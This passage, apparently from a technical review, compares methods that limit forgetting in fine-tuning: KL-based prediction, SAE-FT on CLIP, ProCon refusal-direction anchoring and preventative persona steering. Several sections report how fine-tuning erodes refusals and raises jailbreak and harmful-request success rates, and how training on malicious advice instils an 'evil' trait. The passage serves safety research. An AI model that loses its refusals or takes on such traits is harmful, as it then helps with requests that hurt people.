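| Activations, by two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

In the language models, the fit for KL divergence was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

In the table, the ordinary distance between predictions did no better than Fisher-weighted weight change, so the results do not simply favour outputs over weights. Change in activations did no better either, which is a poor sign for methods that penalise every such change equally.

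### From predicting forgetting to preventing it

A good predictor of forgetting in unprotected networks isn't necessarily the best thing to protect. In an earlier example, the old loss rose by ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ were the changes to two weights. Suppose three training runs change the weights by (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, −1). The old loss rises by 0, 0 and 2, so the run with the smallest weight change causes all the forgetting. The size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly here, but keeping the difference between the two weights constant would prevent it entirely. The low R² for weight change is therefore evidence against penalising all weight changes equally, but it is little evidence about whether protecting a well-chosen direction would work.

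A different limitation of a high R² is that something else could cause both the KL divergence and the forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct predictions closest to the original network's for each digit, and drew training labels from them. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the target predictions and forgetting changed with them. But they did this only in the small network, and they chose labels instead of adding a penalty.

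*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles raised its accuracy on them by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the puzzles by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

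However, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in two smaller models. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The low correlation comes partly from combining very different tasks. The KL divergence reached 1,255 for the arithmetic puzzles but never exceeded 61 for the other two tasks. I calculated the correlation for each task from the published figures, and it is 0.75 for instruction following, 0.90 for general knowledge and 0.90 for arithmetic, though each is based on only six trained models.

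Even these higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated either a larger model or its own earlier correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between these two kinds, the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence is therefore a good warning of severe forgetting but a poor way to rank similar methods.

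Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning normally included a KL penalty on the model's outputs, but removing it made little difference to forgetting except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when they generated new answers from the model at the start of each round.

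### When the old behaviour loses its share

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows mathematically how a behaviour can disappear during post-training (training after the initial pretraining) even if its own parameters stay the same. The paper models a network as producing its old behaviour with probability β and its new behaviour with probability 1 − β. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output, the network has already learned both perfectly, and training can change only β.

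If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the loss is

−log(1 − β)

This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1, and 0 at β = 0. Training therefore pushes the old behaviour's share towards zero. Freezing the old behaviour's parameters would not prevent this, just as freezing the lemon computation did not stop the fruit program from answering "banana".

The result is different if training compares the model's own outputs with a target that keeps a share α for the old behaviour. The loss is then

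β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

which is lowest when β = α. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty this way. They also show that supervised fine-tuning keeps a share λ for the old behaviour if a fraction λ of the training examples come from it.

Much of the protection comes from the target, which already includes the old behaviour. With the same target, measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, as supervised fine-tuning does, would also give β = α. So the mathematics mainly supports including some record of the old behaviour in training. It is less informative about damage to features shared by both tasks, because the old and new behaviours have separate parameters in this model.

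### Penalising changes in dictionary features

A developer can also apply the penalty inside the network. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SAE-FT. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors in the same space, so it can classify a picture by finding the class description with the closest vector. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the picture vectors kept only 19% of their original dictionary features.

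SAE-FT trains a top-k sparse autoencoder on the original picture vectors, with 2,048 features of which 16 are active for each picture. It then keeps this dictionary fixed and adds two penalties to fine-tuning:

residual penalty = ‖Δr − DΔs‖²

addition penalty = (1/p) Σ |sₖ|, over the features k that were inactive in the original model

Here Δr is the change in a picture's vector, Δs is the change in its feature strengths, D contains the decoder directions, and p is the number of features in the dictionary. The residual penalty discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The addition penalty discourages new features but lets existing ones strengthen or weaken.

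Suppose a dictionary has three features, and their strengths for a picture are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Changing them to 0.3, 0.8 and 0 adds nothing to the addition penalty, but changing them to 0.8, 0 and 0.3 adds 0.3/3 = 0.1. In one real example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the model answered correctly.

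The table compares SAE-FT with simpler methods. The last column averages four collections of pictures that differ from the training photographs, such as sketches:

| Method | ImageNet | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in the picture vectors, ‖Δr‖² | 82.8% | 64.5% |
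| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

All three remedies helped, but the dictionary added almost nothing to the plain penalty on the picture vectors. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge this, and see the dictionary's main advantage as finer control over which features change. Averaging the weights, with no penalty on outputs or features, did nearly as well on the other collections. SAE-FT had a larger lead over the plain penalty in identifying animals in pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, a task the original CLIP did badly. It scored 38.1 compared with 34.7, though its score varied by about 1.6 points between runs.

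The result also depends on the dictionary. When Morelli and colleagues allowed 32 active features instead of 16, accuracy on artistic pictures fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, almost as low as the 71.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Halving or doubling the size of the dictionary lowered accuracy to 76.0%. They did not readjust the strength of the penalties, and doing so might have recovered some of the loss. Another random seed could also produce a different set of features to protect.

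SAE-FT resembles output matching in that it constrains the classifier's input vector, so it does not test whether penalties on features in earlier layers would work.

### Anchoring the refusal direction

Researchers can anchor the refusal direction without a dictionary. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated this direction as they fine-tuned three chat models. It moved away from its original position in all three, most sharply early in training.

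Their method, ProCon, discourages this movement. It records how far each training token's activation points along the original refusal direction r, then penalises any change:

ProCon penalty = average over examples of Σ |rᵀxₜ − rᵀx₀|

The sum is over the answer's tokens at every layer, x₀ is an activation in the original model, and xₜ is the same activation later in training. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and the original activation is (2, 1), its component along r is 2. Moving the activation to (2.8, 0.4) leaves the component at 2, so there is no penalty. Moving it to (2, 0) lowers the component to 1.2, so the penalty is 0.8.

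Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 6,700 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Successful harmful requests | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| Safety layers frozen (SPPFT) | 47.4% | 59.6% |
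| Moderate ProCon penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| Strong ProCon penalty early in training | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| 1,000 added safety examples | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% |

In this test, anchoring the direction preserved refusals better than freezing layers and let the model learn more. When Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to the data, 67.1% of harmful requests succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, 76.2% with the safety layers frozen, and 39.8% with the strong early penalty.

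The comparison covers only one way of freezing weights, and the benefit varied between models. In Llama 3, the moderate penalty reduced the share of successful requests only from 71.3% to 62.7%, but the strong early penalty reduced it to 37.9%. A strong penalty throughout training also reduced performance on the new task.

Du and colleagues think refusals are lost partly because the refusal direction moves. Their results fit this explanation, but the main comparisons do not include a penalty along a random direction, which would show how much of the benefit depends on r. Some of the apparent movement may also come from errors in recalculating the direction, since *Beyond Surface Alignment* found such recalculations unreliable.

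*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position where researchers find the direction. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, building the original direction into the weights of the new layer cut the success score of an automated attack from 31 to 4, so the original direction could still cause refusals. ProCon applies its penalty to all layers, which avoids having to choose one.

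*RefusalGuard* (2026) also constrains refusal-related representations during fine-tuning. It reports attack success rates comparable to the original models' and competitive performance on the new tasks.

### Steering during training

Preventative steering uses a direction in activation space to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. Researchers calculate one in the same way as the refusal direction, but from answers with and without the trait. During fine-tuning, they add the resulting vector v to the activations h at one layer:

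h̃ = h + εv

The researchers stop adding the vector after training. Suppose the training data fit best when the activation's component along v is 3, but it starts at 1. Ordinary training raises it to 3. If the researchers add 2 during training, the total is already 3, so fitting the data doesn't require changing the original component. If they add 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the original component to −1.

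Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice. The model's average score for "evil" answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 with steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length retained 98% of the trait, and steering with a sycophancy vector retained 95%, so the vector's direction matters. Reversing the training signal along the "evil" direction changed how much of the trait the model acquired, as predicted, but this signal did not explain the whole effect.

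Steering also interfered with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters and tested whether the model would still learn to write in capitals. It used capitals in 99.4% of its text after ordinary training but only 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering blocked the malicious trait almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals.

Steering one trait can change another behaviour even more than the trait itself. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers containing invented facts and steered along a hallucination vector. The table shows how often the models invented facts and how often harmful requests succeeded, with no steering and with the strongest steering tested:

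| Model | Invented facts, with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

General knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test would have missed this side effect. Here the side effect improved safety, but steering Llama against sycophancy raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences like this one could be chance.

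### What each kind of protection can guarantee

Output matching does not require locating features, but it may allow the internal structure to change. The two lemon networks gave identical scores using different neurons. Morelli and colleagues found a milder case in CLIP. With the plain penalty, the overall arrangement of the picture vectors barely changed, yet only 67% of the original dictionary features remained active. SAE-FT raised this to 78%. Some of the difference could be a side effect of keeping only 16 features for each picture, since a small change in strength can replace one feature with another.

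Keeping outputs similar often seems to go with keeping features similar. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training on a new task, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had learned the task about equally well. But this doesn't show that an output penalty alone would have the same effect, because reinforcement learning also changes the examples the model learns from.

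Freezing has practical advantages over output and feature penalties. Those penalties need inputs for comparison and a record of the outputs or features the original model produced for them. Morelli and colleagues kept a copy of the original image encoder in memory during training, which raised memory use by about 9%. Once the developer has chosen which weights to freeze, freezing needs neither the inputs nor the record, and a simple rule such as freezing the lowest layers needs no old data even for that choice.

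A developer can also check a freeze exactly by confirming that none of the frozen weights changed. If the frozen part is an isolated core, its computation then stays the same for every input, including untested ones, which output matching cannot guarantee. But the weights in Lee and colleagues' frozen layers did not change, and the model still stopped refusing. A penalty on changed answers to harmful requests would at least have measured that behaviour.
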